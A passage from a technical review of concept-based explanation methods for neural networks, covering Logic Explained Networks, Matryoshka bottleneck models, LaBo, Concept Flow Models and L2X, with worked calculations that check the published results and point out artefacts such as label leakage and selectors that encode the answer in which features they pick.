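Barbiero and colleagues tested the network on two sets of records and two sets of images. For the images, a separate network first predicted the concepts from the pixels.

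| Dataset | Task | Concepts | λ | τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-II | Predict whether an intensive-care patient recovers or dies | 90 | 10⁻³ | 0.7 |
| V-Dem | Predict whether a country is an electoral democracy | 82 | 10⁻⁵ | 5 |
| MNIST | Tell even handwritten digits from odd ones | 10 | 10⁻⁷ | 5 |
| CUB | Identify 200 bird species | 108 | 10⁻⁴ | 0.7 |

They trained each model five times, each time holding out a different fifth of the data. The comparison included decision trees, Bayesian rule lists (ordered if-then rules built from frequent combinations of concepts) and an older Logic Explained Network, the ψ network, which prunes most of its connections. They limited the trees' height to keep their rules short. Formula length is the number of terms, and consistency measures how often the same concepts appear in the formulas from the five runs.

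| | MIMIC-II | V-Dem | MNIST | CUB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, entropy network | 79.05% | 94.51% | 99.81% | 92.95% |
| Accuracy, decision tree | 77.53% | 85.61% | 99.75% | 81.62% |
| Accuracy, ordinary neural network | 77.81% | 94.53% | 99.72% | 93.10% |
| Formula length, entropy network | 3.50 | 3.10 | 50.00 | 3.74 |
| Formula length, decision tree | 66.60 | 30.20 | 47.50 | 45.92 |
| Fidelity, entropy network | 79.11% | 90.90% | 99.63% | 99.86% |
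| Consistency, entropy network | 28.75% | 46.25% | 100% | 35.52% |
| Consistency, decision tree | 40.49% | 72.00% | 41.67% | 21.47% |
| Consistency, Bayesian rule list | 30.48% | 73.33% | 100% | 42.86% |

The entropy network loses little or no accuracy compared with an ordinary neural network. Barbiero and colleagues claimed in the preprint's abstract that it matched black-box performance, but they left that claim out of the abstract published in 2022. Accuracy on the bird photographs is far above the 80.1% that Koh and colleagues' best bottleneck model reached on them, so comparing methods within this study is safer than comparing them across studies.

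The entropy network's clearest gain is its short formulas, which have between three and four terms on three of the four datasets, while the trees have 30 or more. The formulas' F1 scores, which combine the share of "yes" answers that are right with the share of true cases found, are slightly lower than those of the rule lists on all four datasets, for example 89.88% against 91.21% on V-Dem. But the V-Dem rule lists have 146 terms on average, and the rule lists for the bird dataset took three days to learn, compared with three minutes for the entropy network.

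Fidelity varies more. On MIMIC-II, the formula's prediction differs from the network's for about one patient in five, so a doctor who relied on the formula would often be wrong about what the network predicts. Concepts that fall below the threshold but still influence the prediction could cause such a gap. Barbiero and colleagues note that MIMIC-II is the exception but do not investigate why.

The 99.86% for the birds may be less impressive than it looks. If the score counts a separate yes-or-no answer for each species, a formula that is always false would match an accurate network's output about 99.5% of the time, because each species makes up only 0.5% of the photographs. The F1 score of 95.24% is harder to inflate this way and is still high.

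Fidelity also does not show whether an input can satisfy the formulas for several classes or for none. On MIMIC-II, one formula predicts recovery for patients with no liver disease, no stroke and no malignancy. The other predicts death for patients who have a malignancy, or who are old and have an abnormal first-day intravenous value. A younger stroke patient without a malignancy satisfies neither formula, while an old patient with none of the three diseases satisfies both if the intravenous value is abnormal. This can happen because each class has its own entropy layer and its own set of kept concepts, and nothing in the loss requires each patient to satisfy exactly one formula.

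### Correlated concepts and low consistency

The consistency scores matter to anyone who treats the kept concepts as a finding about the task. On V-Dem, training on a slightly different part of the data changes about half of the concepts in the formula. Decision trees are more consistent on both V-Dem and MIMIC-II. The network trails the rule lists by 27 percentage points on V-Dem, although Barbiero and colleagues describe it as a close second.

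Correlated concepts are a likely cause. If one concept is an exact copy of another, the classification loss is the same whichever one the network uses. The entropy penalty favours using just one, since an even split has an entropy of 1 bit and a single concept has 0. As the calculation above showed, the penalty widens any lead one concept already has, so the random starting weights can determine which one the network keeps. If each of five runs picks one of the two at random, any two runs agree half the time, and all five agree one time in 16.

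*The Arbitrary-Placement Problem in Entropy-Minimizing Selection, and a Residual-Entropy Formulation*, a preprint from October 2026, documents this kind of dependence on the starting point in a different task, using entropy minimisation to find the scarcest class in an imbalanced dataset. With entropy alone, four of the starting points kept their initial class in all 80 runs. A modified measure increased the share of correct identifications from 77.5% to 93.8%. The experiment does not involve Logic Explained Networks, where the classification loss can correct a bad start, but in both cases entropy is equally low whichever option holds all the weight.

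MIMIC-II, V-Dem and CUB all contain many interchangeable concepts. Barbiero and colleagues split the continuous hospital measurements in MIMIC-II into yes-or-no ranges, such as low, normal and high age, so any two of the three determine the third. Many of the 82 V-Dem indices describe overlapping aspects of democracy. The bird attributes in CUB are also correlated, because all images of a species share the same labels.

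However, the study does not isolate the cause. The training data differ between runs, and a small change in the weights can move a concept across the threshold. Decision trees were also trained on correlated concepts, yet they were more consistent on two datasets. Their formulas were much longer, which gives different runs more chances to share concepts, but the trees for the bird dataset had equally long formulas and were the least consistent of all. A cleaner experiment would add an exact copy of a concept, train repeatedly on the same data with different starting weights, and count how often the copy replaces the original.

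### How much the penalty contributes

The only perfect consistency score comes from MNIST, where the penalty was almost zero. Ten concepts have an entropy of at most 3.32 bits, reached when all are equally important, so at λ = 10⁻⁷ the penalty for both classes together can't exceed 0.0000007 bits. A penalty this small makes sense for this task, since many digits matter and a strong preference for a few would hurt. But the formula for "even" uses all ten digits, and a method that keeps every concept in every run will always get a perfect consistency score.

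That formula has five conjunctions of ten terms each, such as "two, and not zero, and not one, and not three" and so on through the digits. Every image shows exactly one digit, so "zero or two or four or six or eight" would give the same answers in five terms. General rules for simplifying logic cannot produce this shorter version because they do not include the fact that the digits exclude each other.

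On V-Dem, Barbiero and colleagues tried twelve combinations of settings, with temperatures from 4 to 6 and the penalty weight λ from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻³. Increasing λ a thousandfold did not reliably shorten the formulas. At a temperature of 4, the average formula length went from 1.70 terms to 2.50, 3.10 and 2.00 as λ rose. Model accuracy stayed between 94.05% and 94.86%. Chance variation appears to be at least as large as any effect of λ, since the settings used in the main experiment gave an average of 3.10 terms in that experiment and 1.60 in this one.

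Barbiero and colleagues conclude that the settings have only minor effects within this range, which is reassuring for a user who has to choose them. But the experiment doesn't show how much the penalty itself shortens the formulas. The softmax, the threshold and the validation filter would all remove terms even without the penalty, and none of the twelve combinations sets λ to zero to isolate their effect.

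### The eight-row table

The direct evidence for the penalty is a small comparison with the L1 penalty, a common alternative that adds up the absolute values of the weights. Barbiero and colleagues trained networks on this table:

| Row | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | x₄ | y | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
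| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 7 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The target y is true if exactly one of x₁ and x₂ is true, and the target z is true if x₃ or x₄ is true. Two networks with an entropy layer, one using an L1 penalty and the other an entropy penalty, each trained for 18,000 passes through the table. With the L1 penalty, x₃ ended with a rescaled score of about 0.99 for y, almost the maximum, although y does not depend on x₃. With the entropy penalty, that score was nearly zero, and the extracted formulas matched the rules.

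Barbiero and colleagues explain that the L1 penalty is too lenient towards features that are uncorrelated with the class. The table does not bear this out, because x₃ and y are correlated. The target is false in both rows where x₃ is true, and true in two of the other six. Before anything is known, the uncertainty about y is 0.811 bits, since y is true in two rows out of eight. The mutual information of each concept with y follows:

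- If x₃ is true, no uncertainty remains. If it is false, y is true in one row out of three, which leaves 0.918 bits. The average is 0.75 × 0.918 = 0.689, so x₃ provides 0.123 bits. The same calculation holds for x₄.
- If x₁ is true, y is true in one row out of two, which leaves 1 bit. If it is false, y is true in one row out of six, which leaves 0.650 bits. The average is 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.650 = 0.738, so x₁ provides 0.074 bits. The same calculation holds for x₂.

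Ranking by mutual information therefore puts the two concepts that are absent from y's rule above the two that are in it. Adding concepts one at a time by conditional mutual information also fails, because after x₃ the search would choose x₄, which adds 0.082 bits, over x₁, which adds 0.033. A search by mutual information would find the right pair only if it worked backward from the full list, as with the headlights. The entropy network also succeeds on this task.

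The comparison with L1 is less conclusive. Both penalties had the same coefficient, λ = 10⁻⁴, but they measure different quantities on different scales, so a stronger L1 penalty might also have removed x₃.

The table also cannot show that the L1 network's high score for x₃ misdescribes the network. No row has x₃ true together with exactly one of x₁ and x₂, so the rule "exactly one of x₁ and x₂, and not x₃" fits all eight rows as well as the intended rule does. If the L1 network learned this longer rule, the high score is accurate. The entropy penalty favours the shorter rule, which happens to be the one that generated the labels. If the longer rule had generated them, the table would be identical, and the penalty would have removed a concept that matters.

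### Later versions for text, malware and graphs

Later work has changed how the network selects its concepts and conjunctions. In *Extending Logic Explained Networks to Text Classification*, Jain, Ciravegna and colleagues (2022) adapted the method to text, where the concepts are words. They found that explanations of single predictions tended to be "noisy and verbose", so they perturbed the words of the input to test the network's behaviour as well as its weights. They reported that the resulting explanations were more faithful than those of LIME, a widely used method that scores individual features, and that survey participants found them more useful.

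To explain a whole class, the text version tries every combination of the single-prediction formulas and keeps the most accurate. In *Explainable Malware Detection with Tailored Logic Explained Networks*, Anthony, Giannini and colleagues (2024) object that the number of combinations doubles with each additional formula, so 30 formulas give more than a billion. Ranking the formulas by their individual accuracy takes less computation, but it favours formulas that catch many malicious programs and also flag many harmless ones. Anthony and colleagues instead set a minimum precision, the share of a formula's alarms that are correct, and keep adjusting it while the combined formula improves. In several of their experiments they also used a decision-tree method to cut the list of features before training, so the network chose only from the remaining features.

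*Global Explainability of GNNs via Logic Combination of Learned Concepts* (Azzolin, Longa and colleagues, 2022) presents GLGExplainer, a method for explaining graph neural networks, which classify structures made of connected nodes, such as molecules. GLGExplainer collects the parts of each graph that seem to matter for its classification, groups similar parts into concepts, and trains a Logic Explained Network to predict the classifier's output from those concepts. The team, which includes Barbiero, switched off the mechanism that encourages the entropy layer to use few concepts, and their loss has no entropy term for the importance weights. They considered the mechanism unnecessary because the rest of the system already encourages informative concepts. To keep the formulas short, they chose the smallest number of concepts that gave satisfactory results, which was six, two and four on their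 three datasets.

When Azzolin and colleagues rounded the assignments so that each graph part counted as exactly one concept, the fidelity of the formulas more than doubled. Penalizing the entropy of the assignments did not have the same effect. On test graphs, the method's predictions matched the original classifier's 96%, 81% and 85% of the time, averaged over five runs.

One of its formulas reproduced the classifier's mistake. In a synthetic dataset, graphs that contain a house, a grid and a wheel belong to class 0, but the classifier put every such training graph in class 1. The formula also puts them in class 1, which is good evidence that it describes the classifier's output and not just the labels.

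A later test by the developers of a competing method was much less favourable. Geng, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *LogicXGNN*, argue that users see only an example subgraph for each concept, not the internal concept scores. They therefore applied GLGExplainer's formulas using those subgraphs, and counted an answer as wrong if a graph satisfied no class's formula or more than one. Agreement with the classifier was 31.09% on the synthetic graphs, where Azzolin and colleagues had reported 96%, and 38.98% on molecules that may cause mutations, where they had reported 81%.

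The formulas for the molecules also conflicted. A subgraph indicating one class was part of a subgraph indicating the other, so a molecule could satisfy both formulas, as some MIMIC-II patients do. Over three runs, the stability of GLGExplainer's subgraphs was 40%, compared with 66.67% for the competing method. These figures apply to the whole system, including the extraction and grouping of graph parts, and the entropy layer's own selection was switched off, so they do not measure how stable that selection is. A direct test would have to vary the starting weights while keeping the concepts fixed.

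## Ranking concepts before training: Matryoshka models and LaBo

A Logic Explained Network selects its concepts while it learns to classify. Matryoshka concept bottleneck models and LaBo (short for "Language in a Bottle") instead score candidate concepts first, then train a classifier on those that scored well. The Matryoshka models use concepts that people have annotated, while LaBo uses phrases from a language model. Both scores come from information theory, but they favour opposite kinds of concepts.

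### One order, several classifiers

A Matryoshka model can predict the class from its first 8 concepts, its first 16, or the full list. Chen and colleagues designed it for people who correct a bottleneck model's concept scores by hand and want to check as few as possible.

They first rank the concepts with mRMR, the rule from the slippery-road example that subtracts a candidate's average redundancy from its relevance. They compute this ranking once, using only the true concept and class labels, and never change it.

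An image network then learns to predict a score for every concept, and a fixed step puts the scores in the mRMR order. Several linear classifiers, called heads, use the scores in parallel. For the bird photographs, the smallest head receives the first 8 scores and the largest receives all 112. The training loss adds up the errors of all the heads and the errors in the concept scores. Every head uses the first 8 concepts, so every head influences how the network predicts them. Among the heads, only the largest influences the last concept. A user who has time to check 16 concepts can discard the others without retraining.

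The table gives the accuracy of the heads on three datasets. LAD covers animals, fruit, vehicles and other things, with attributes such as "tastes sweet" and "can be driven". CelebA contains photographs of faces, and the task is to predict whether annotators called the person attractive.

| Concepts used | Birds (CUB) | LAD | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 40.94% | 7.76% | 79.40% |
| 16 | 63.24% | 14.64% | 79.50% |
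| 32 | 71.80% | 35.40% | 79.52% |
| 64 | 73.21% | 67.34% | – |
| All | 73.20% (112) | 97.89% (256) | 79.58% (40) |

On the birds, the last 80 concepts add only 1.4 percentage points. Eight concepts are too few because eight yes-or-no answers have only 256 possible combinations. With 200 species, some will almost certainly share a combination. The network also gets each of the first eight concepts right only 92.44% of the time. If the errors were independent, it would get all eight right in 53% of the photographs.

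Chen and colleagues trained a second model on the bird data with the concepts in a random order. With 8 concepts, its F1 score was about 3%, compared with nearly 34% for the model that used the mRMR order. The gap was almost 40 percentage points with 16 concepts and disappeared with all 112.

LAD needs far more concepts. Its early concepts overlap, probably because many of them separate the same broad groups, such as fruit and vehicles. "Tastes sweet", in fifth place, provides 0.79 bits of information about the class, but its redundancies with the four concepts before it add up to 0.95 bits. Since mRMR subtracts only the average redundancy, 0.24 bits, the concept still ranks high. The fifth bird concept, by comparison, has an average redundancy of 0.01 bits.

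The CelebA results, which seem to be the strongest evidence for a short list, are probably an artefact. CelebA has 40 attributes, and "attractive" is the target, which should leave 39 concepts. But the largest head uses 40, and the published ranking puts "attractive" first. If the model was trained with that list, one of its first eight concepts was the target itself. That would also explain why accuracy became nearly perfect once the first three concepts were set to their true values.

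The same ranking puts "5 o'clock shadow" second, although it has almost no relevance to the target. When the kept set contains only the target, every other candidate's redundancy equals its relevance, so all 39 scores are exactly zero. The program has to break the tie, and "5 o'clock shadow" comes first alphabetically.

### Relevance when a whole species shares its labels

In the bird data of Koh and colleagues, every bird of a species has the same concept labels, so a concept's mutual information with the species equals the concept's entropy. The highest and lowest relevance scores that Chen and colleagues publish are consistent with this.

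The top concept has a relevance of 0.6931. Chen and colleagues use natural logarithms, so this is exactly 1 bit. A yes-or-no concept reaches that value only if half of the photographs have it and the species determines it completely. Seven of the eight lowest concepts have relevances between 0.284 and 0.290 bits. A concept present in ten of 200 equally common species has an entropy of 0.286 bits, and Koh and colleagues kept only concepts present in at least ten species.

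Ranking by relevance here therefore just selects concepts present in about half of the species, which is reasonable for a short list that has to work for all 200. The relevances of the top eight concepts add up to 7.85 bits, slightly more than the 7.64 needed to identify a species. The relevances of eight concepts drawn at random from the list would add up to about 5 bits on average, so even without overlap these concepts could not identify every species, however well the network predicted them.

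The poor result of the random order may therefore have little to do with redundancy. Ranking concepts only by how close their base rates are to one half would also have put informative concepts at the front. Comparing mRMR with that ranking would show how much the redundancy term contributes.

Redundancy may contribute little, because its largest average in the whole bird ranking is 0.10 bits, while relevance ranges from 0.23 to 1 bit. The concept with that largest average is in 18th place, and its redundancies with the 17 concepts before it add up to 1.72 bits. That is far more than its relevance of 0.95 bits, but dividing by 17 makes the redundancy almost negligible. The growing list dilutes redundancy, as the concept "photograph taken on a Tuesday" did in the slippery-road example.

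Some of the names in the published list also look wrong. "Orange bill" ranks second, with a relevance of almost exactly 1 bit, which would mean that about half of the species have orange bills. The score for "spatulate bill", a spoon-shaped bill that few birds have, would mean that 41% or 59% of the species have one. The names may be attached to the wrong data columns. This mistake would not change the accuracy, since the heads use only the numbers, but it would make the explanations false.

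### Does the classifier follow the order?

Chen and colleagues report that mRMR is stable, since the sets of the top 8, 16, 24 and 32 concepts were identical across five random seeds. But the mRMR formula has no random component, so the same labels give the same order, except where candidates tie. The perfect agreement is therefore not evidence of which concepts a trained model uses.

Better evidence comes from a separate bottleneck model that they trained on all 112 concepts without any ordering. Its final layer has one weight for each concept and species, so each concept has 200 weights. They ranked the concepts by the sum of the absolute values of these weights. The rank correlation with the mRMR order was 0.934, where 1 would mean the two orders are identical. Correcting concepts in either order also fixed wrong predictions at nearly the same rate.

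The correlation connects the order to a trained classifier, but base rates could account for much of it. A concept present in half of the species helps to separate every species from many others, so it should have large weights for all of them, while a concept present in only ten species matters mainly for identifying those ten. The sum of the weights would then favour concepts with a base rate near one half, as the mRMR order does.

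A concept can also have a large sum of weights and no effect on the answer. The classifier picks the species with the highest total, so a concept with a weight of 2 for each of the 200 species would raise every total equally and leave the answer unchanged, even though its weights add up to 400.

Another result is harder to interpret. The standard Matryoshka model trains the concept scores and the heads together, and its 16-concept head reaches 63.24%. Chen and colleagues also trained a sequential version, learning the concepts first and then the heads. It reached 72.09% with 16 concepts, nearly nine percentage points more, and 73.75% with all 112.

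Chen and colleagues do not explain this gap, and their explanation of a related one makes it more puzzling. An ordinary bottleneck model with the same 16 concepts, trained jointly, reached 65.84%, slightly more than the Matryoshka head. They say it did better because training could distort its concepts more to improve the species prediction. By that argument, the sequential version should do worst, because the species labels cannot distort its concepts.

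Accuracy with 16 predicted concepts evidently depends a great deal on how the model was trained. The predicted scores may also carry information about the species that the true concepts lack, which is known as leakage. Accuracy with the true values is a cleaner measure of what the concepts themselves provide, and it was 88.71% for the first 16 concepts and 98.46% for the first 32. These figures support the claim that a short list can identify most of the species, but they don't show which concepts the model relies on when it predicts them from a photograph.

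### LaBo's score

Chen and colleagues start from concepts that annotators have already marked in every image, but LaBo, which Yang, Panagopoulou and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Language in a Bottle*, needs no such annotation. It uses the language model GPT-3 to describe each class in response to prompts such as "describe the shape of the" followed by the class name. A second language model then cuts the sentences into short phrases and removes the class names to produce the candidate concepts.

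LaBo matches phrases with images using CLIP, a vision-language model that turns both into lists of numbers called embeddings. CLIP learned from captioned images to give matching images and phrases similar embeddings, so the similarity between the two embeddings can serve as a concept score. A linear layer then predicts the class from these scores.

The selection step comes before that layer. LaBo first averages a phrase's similarity to the training images of each class, and then divides the averages by their sum, so that they become shares s₁, s₂ and so on that add up to one. The phrase's score is the negative entropy of these shares,

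D(c) = Σ s_y log₂ s_y,

which is highest when one class has the entire similarity. With four classes and shares of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, the entropy is 0.24 bits, so D is −0.24. Four equal shares have an entropy of 2 bits, so D is −2 and the phrase ranks last.

If entropy were the only criterion, LaBo might keep many versions of the same description. Yang and colleagues therefore add a coverage term. For every candidate t, kept or not, it takes the similarity in wording to the closest phrase in the kept set S. The total to maximise is

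a Σ D(c) + b Σ max sim(t, c),

where the first sum runs over the kept phrases, the second runs over all candidates, and a and b set the balance.

Suppose the candidates are "red breast", "red chest" and "long beak". The first two have a similarity of 0.95, and each has a similarity of 0.5 to "long beak". Keeping "red breast" alone gives a coverage of 1 + 0.95 + 0.5 = 2.45. Adding "red chest" raises this by only 0.05, while adding "long beak" raises it by 0.5. LaBo adds phrases one at a time, always taking the one with the largest gain. A function is called submodular if adding an item raises it less when the set already contains more.

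The coverage term compares the wording of concepts, whereas mRMR compares how often they occur together. In the slippery-road example, "wet road" and "umbrellas" almost always appear in the same photographs, but coverage would treat them as complementary because their wording is quite different. Conversely, "red wings" and "blue wings" are similar phrases, although a bird with one seldom has the other.

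### Opposite preferences

LaBo and the Matryoshka model can rank two concepts in opposite orders when applied to the same 200 equally common species. Suppose one concept is present in one species and the other in 100, and that each concept's similarity is divided equally among the species that have it and is zero for the rest.

| Concept present in | Mutual information with the species | Entropy of LaBo's shares |
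|---|---|---|
| 1 species | 0.045 bits | 0 bits |
| 100 species | 1 bit | 6.64 bits |

Mutual information ranks the second concept first, because learning whether a bird has it rules out half of the species either way. LaBo's score depends only on which species match the phrase, and ignores what the absence of a concept would rule out. A phrase that matches only one species has the lowest possible entropy.

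Each preference suits its method, because a Matryoshka model needs a few concepts that serve all classes, while LaBo selects phrases class by class and needs ones that distinguish each class. LaBo's averages give every class the same weight however many images it has, so concepts do not score lower because their class is rare. But a reader who knows only that a method "selects concepts by entropy" could not tell which of the two concepts it would keep.

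### Low entropy without detection

The shares show how a phrase's similarity is divided among the classes, but not how strong it is. Suppose the average similarities of a phrase to four classes are 0.30, 0.20, 0.20 and 0.20. The shares are 0.333, 0.222, 0.222 and 0.222, and the entropy is 1.975 bits. Another phrase with similarities of 0.030, 0.020, 0.020 and 0.020 has the same shares and therefore the same entropy, even though CLIP hardly connects it with any of the images.

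The example also shows how little the scores vary. The first class's similarity is 50% higher than that of each other class, yet the entropy is only 0.025 bits below its maximum of 2. CLIP's similarities between images and phrases usually fall in a narrow range, so shares such as 0.97 and 0.01 rarely occur, and small errors in the averages can change the ranking.

Even when a phrase is strongly similar to one class, CLIP may not have found the property in the image. It may link the phrase to the class because the words often appear together in captions. Wang and Paschke (2026), in *Concept Flow Models*, found active concepts that were absent from the image, such as "orange streaks" for a belted kingfisher. They note that Yang and colleagues had observed the same problem, and suspect it arises because CLIP compares a phrase with the whole image rather than with its parts.

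Selection by entropy could make this problem worse if the very specific phrases that have low entropy are also harder for CLIP to recognise.

### Random words

One way to test a selection is to compare it with a random draw from the same candidates. Since those candidates are still sensible descriptions, a harsher test is to compare the selection with nonsense. Wang and Paschke made nonsense concepts by combining one to five random words from an English word list of about 500,000 entries. They trained bottleneck models with these phrases and with an equal number of LaBo's concepts. For reference, they also trained a linear classifier directly on CLIP's image embeddings.

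| Dataset | Concepts | Random phrases | LaBo | Embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 kinds of object) | 60 | 89.20% | 90.93% | 94.59% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 kinds of object) | 200 | 68.50% | 70.98% | 77.53% |
| UCF-101 (101 human actions) | 202 | 79.15% | 84.62% | 95.00% |
| CUB (200 bird species) | 400 | 52.23% | 65.13% | 71.68% |
| TinyImageNet (200 kinds of object) | 400 | 68.78% | 69.86% | 75.25% |

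On three of the five datasets, meaningful concepts improve accuracy by less than 2.5 percentage points. This is because the version of CLIP in this experiment embeds each image as 512 numbers, and the image's similarity to any phrase is a weighted sum of them. The similarities to 512 sufficiently different phrases therefore determine the whole embedding, whatever the phrases mean, and a linear layer can learn from them anything it could have learned from the embedding itself.

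In practice, far fewer phrases are enough for an easy task. On CIFAR-10, Wang and Paschke reached 63.46% accuracy with 8 random phrases, 89.78% with 64, and 92.63% with 512. High accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a model uses its concepts for their meaning. The exception is the birds, where real descriptions did nearly 13 percentage points better than random words, perhaps because the descriptions capture fine differences between species that random phrases mostly miss.

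The same experiments show that selecting concepts before training does not alone make an explanation short. Wang and Paschke found that, on average, about 58 of LaBo's 60 concepts contributed to the prediction of a class on CIFAR-10, and 358 of its 400 on the bird dataset. Because the linear layer uses nearly every concept it receives, a short explanation of any one answer would require a second selection.

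### Five ways to fill the same number of places

Wang and Paschke propose a model that divides the work among several short lists. Their Concept Flow Model arranges the classes in a tree, which on CIFAR-10 first separates animals from vehicles and then makes finer distinctions. Each branching point has its own concepts, and only about seven contribute to the prediction of a CIFAR-10 class. With so few concepts, the choice matters more, and Wang and Paschke compared five ways of making it:

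- *Random* draws from the candidate descriptions, not from the dictionary.
- *Similarity* keeps the phrases with the highest average similarity to all the training images.
- *Orthogonality* keeps phrases whose embeddings differ from each other as much as possible.
- *Submodular* follows LaBo's procedure and balances informativeness against diversity.
- *Lasso* trains a linear classifier on all the candidates with an L1 penalty, which pushes most weights to zero, and keeps the phrases with the largest sums of absolute weights.

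| Dataset | Lasso | Submodular (LaBo) | Orthogonality | Similarity | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 92.26% | 87.18% | 79.31% | 83.79% | 81.25% |
| UCF-101 | 85.44% | 83.29% | 77.51% | 80.85% | 81.79% |
| CUB | 65.79% | 59.71% | 61.63% | 52.08% | 57.54% |

LaBo's procedure beats the random draw on all three datasets, by 5.9, 1.5 and 2.2 percentage points. On the bird dataset, it does worse than choosing phrases by orthogonality, which ignores the classes. Choosing them by similarity does worse than the random draw there, probably because the phrases that match every bird photograph describe birds in general.

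Lasso does better in every comparison, plausibly because it judges the candidates together, so a phrase that duplicates another adds little. It also judges them with a linear classifier, the same kind of model that makes the decision at each branching point. LaBo scores each phrase's entropy separately and measures overlap only by wording. The comparison favours Lasso in one respect, since Wang and Paschke developed the model around it, while LaBo's procedure was designed for a single flat list.

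Lasso optimises accuracy, however, so it does not check whether an image contains the concept. In a correct prediction of "bowling", one of the three most active concepts at the final step was "colored cue ball markings", which belongs to billiards. For a photograph of a painted bunting, a bird with a blue head and a red breast, the two most active concepts at the final step described green wing feathers. The clean and jerk, a weightlifting movement, activated "child-sized cleaning tool", and Wang and Paschke suspect that the word "clean" in the class name was responsible.

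## Selecting for the classifier's own output: Learning to Explain and AnyBottle

LaBo and the Matryoshka models choose concepts associated with the true class. To explain an existing classifier, a method can instead choose concepts associated with the classifier's output. The formulas stay the same, but the two targets differ wherever the classifier is wrong. Suppose half the dogs in a photo collection are huskies, a tenth of the photos show snow, and snow is independent of breed. A classifier labels every dog correctly, except that it calls any dog in snow a husky. "Snow" then provides 0 bits about the label but 0.093 bits about the output, the same as "ice" in the slippery-road example.

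Using the output also removes the need for labels, since the classifier can supply an answer for any photograph. If the classifier is deterministic, the full set of features leaves no uncertainty about its output, so any uncertainty that remains after selection comes from the features left out.

### Learning to Explain

Chen, Song and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Explain*, applied this idea to input features such as words and patches of pixels. Their method, L2X, chooses a separate subset of k features for every input, and the user sets k. A network called the selector receives the input X and picks the subset S. The aim is to find the selector that maximises

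I(X_S;Y),

where X_S stands for the values of the selected features and Y for the classifier's output.

Nobody can compute this directly. There are about 2.6 × 10¹⁹ ways to pick 10 words from a text of 400, and the distribution of the output given each selection is unknown. L2X therefore maximises a lower bound. The mutual information equals

H(Y) + E[log₂ P(Y|X_S)],

and H(Y) does not depend on the selection. A second network, the approximator, supplies an estimate Q in place of the unknown P. On average, log₂ Q is never higher than log₂ P, and the two are equal only if the estimate is exact.

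For example, suppose the classifier answers "yes" half of the time, and the selected features always make one of the two answers 80% likely. The mutual information is 1 − 0.722 = 0.278 bits. If the approximator assigns the likelier answer a probability of only 60%, the bound is 1 − 0.854 = 0.146 bits. Training can raise the bound by improving either the selection or the approximator's estimate.

A single approximator handles every possible subset, because L2X sets the unselected features to zero and passes it the rest. The remaining difficulty is that picking a feature is an all-or-nothing step, which gives gradient-based training nothing to adjust. L2X replaces it with a smooth imitation:

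1. The selector gives each feature i a probability pᵢ. L2X adds random noise to log pᵢ, computed as −log(−log u) with u drawn evenly between 0 and 1.
2. A softmax with a temperature of 0.1 turns the results into weights, usually giving nearly all the weight to one feature.
3. L2X repeats this k times with fresh noise and keeps each feature's largest weight. About k features end up with weights near 1, or fewer if the same one comes up twice.
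4. It multiplies the input by these weights and passes the product to the approximator.

After training, L2X drops the noise and takes the k features with the highest scores. Explaining an input needs one pass through the selector, whereas LIME runs the original classifier thousands of times for each explanation.

In the main experiment, Chen, Song and colleagues explained a network that classifies film reviews as positive or negative with 90% accuracy. L2X picked ten words from each review. When they blanked out all the other words and ran the same network, it gave its original answer for over 90% of the reviews. Online workers who saw only the ten words agreed with the network on 84.4% of 500 reviews, slightly more than the 83.3% reported for people reading the full text. But the workers found some selections neutral, and Chen, Song and colleagues counted those reviews in neither class.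 If they also excluded those reviews from the calculation, 84.4% overstates the agreement.

### How the choice can give away the answer

The selector receives the whole input, including the features it then hides. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, pointed out that the selector can encode the answer in its choice of features.

For example, a classifier might tell cats from dogs, each of which appears in half of the photographs. Features 1 and 2 are background details unrelated to the animal, and the selector can keep only one feature (k = 1). It works out the answer from the whole photograph, then picks feature 1 for a cat and feature 2 for a dog. The approximator only has to learn which feature goes with which animal, and can ignore the features' values. It is right every time, so the training objective corresponds to a full bit of information, even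 though either feature on its own provides 0 bits.

The lower bound does not prevent this, because it assumes that the approximator Q estimates the output from the values of a given subset alone. But Q is trained on each subset using only the inputs for which the selector picked it, so it learns how likely each answer is given both the values and the selector's choice of those features.

Jethani and colleagues prove that this is the best strategy under common conditions. If the input fully determines the class, there are at least as many features as classes, and each additional feature is penalized, the optimal selector never picks more than one feature. Longer selections can encode much more information. The positions of ten words among 400 can carry about 64 bits, while the sentiment of a review needs only one. Selecting concepts separately for each image has the same weakness, because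 the 112 bird concepts form 6,216 possible pairs, more than enough to give each of the 200 species its own.

Codes do appear in practice. Jethani and colleagues trained L2X to identify handwritten digits from a single pixel, and it was correct 96.0% of the time, compared with 97.8% for a network that used the whole image.

A selector can also leave out a feature that matters for every input. Jethani and colleagues generated data in which the sign of one variable determines which of two formulas produces the class. The selector can read that variable and select only the variables used in the correct formula. The approximator can then identify the formula from the selection, without being given the deciding variable. In three such datasets, L2X included the deciding variable for 24%, 31% and 62% of the inputs.

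The film review results are less vulnerable to the problem of a learned code. The original network and the online workers never trained alongside the selector, so they could not have learned a code from it, and the ten words must have conveyed a sentiment by themselves.

### Checking with random subsets

The fix is to train the approximator on subsets that the selector did not choose. Jethani and colleagues keep or hide each feature at random, with equal probability and regardless of the input, so which features remain gives no information about the class. A network trained this way estimates how much the feature values alone reveal about the class. They call it EVAL-X when it is used to grade another method's selections. Their own selection method, REAL-X, trains its selector to pick few features while still letting such a network predict the class well.

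The table gives the results for the digits. INVASE resembles L2X but penalises the number of features instead of fixing it.

| Method | Accuracy with its own predictor | Accuracy under EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|
| L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

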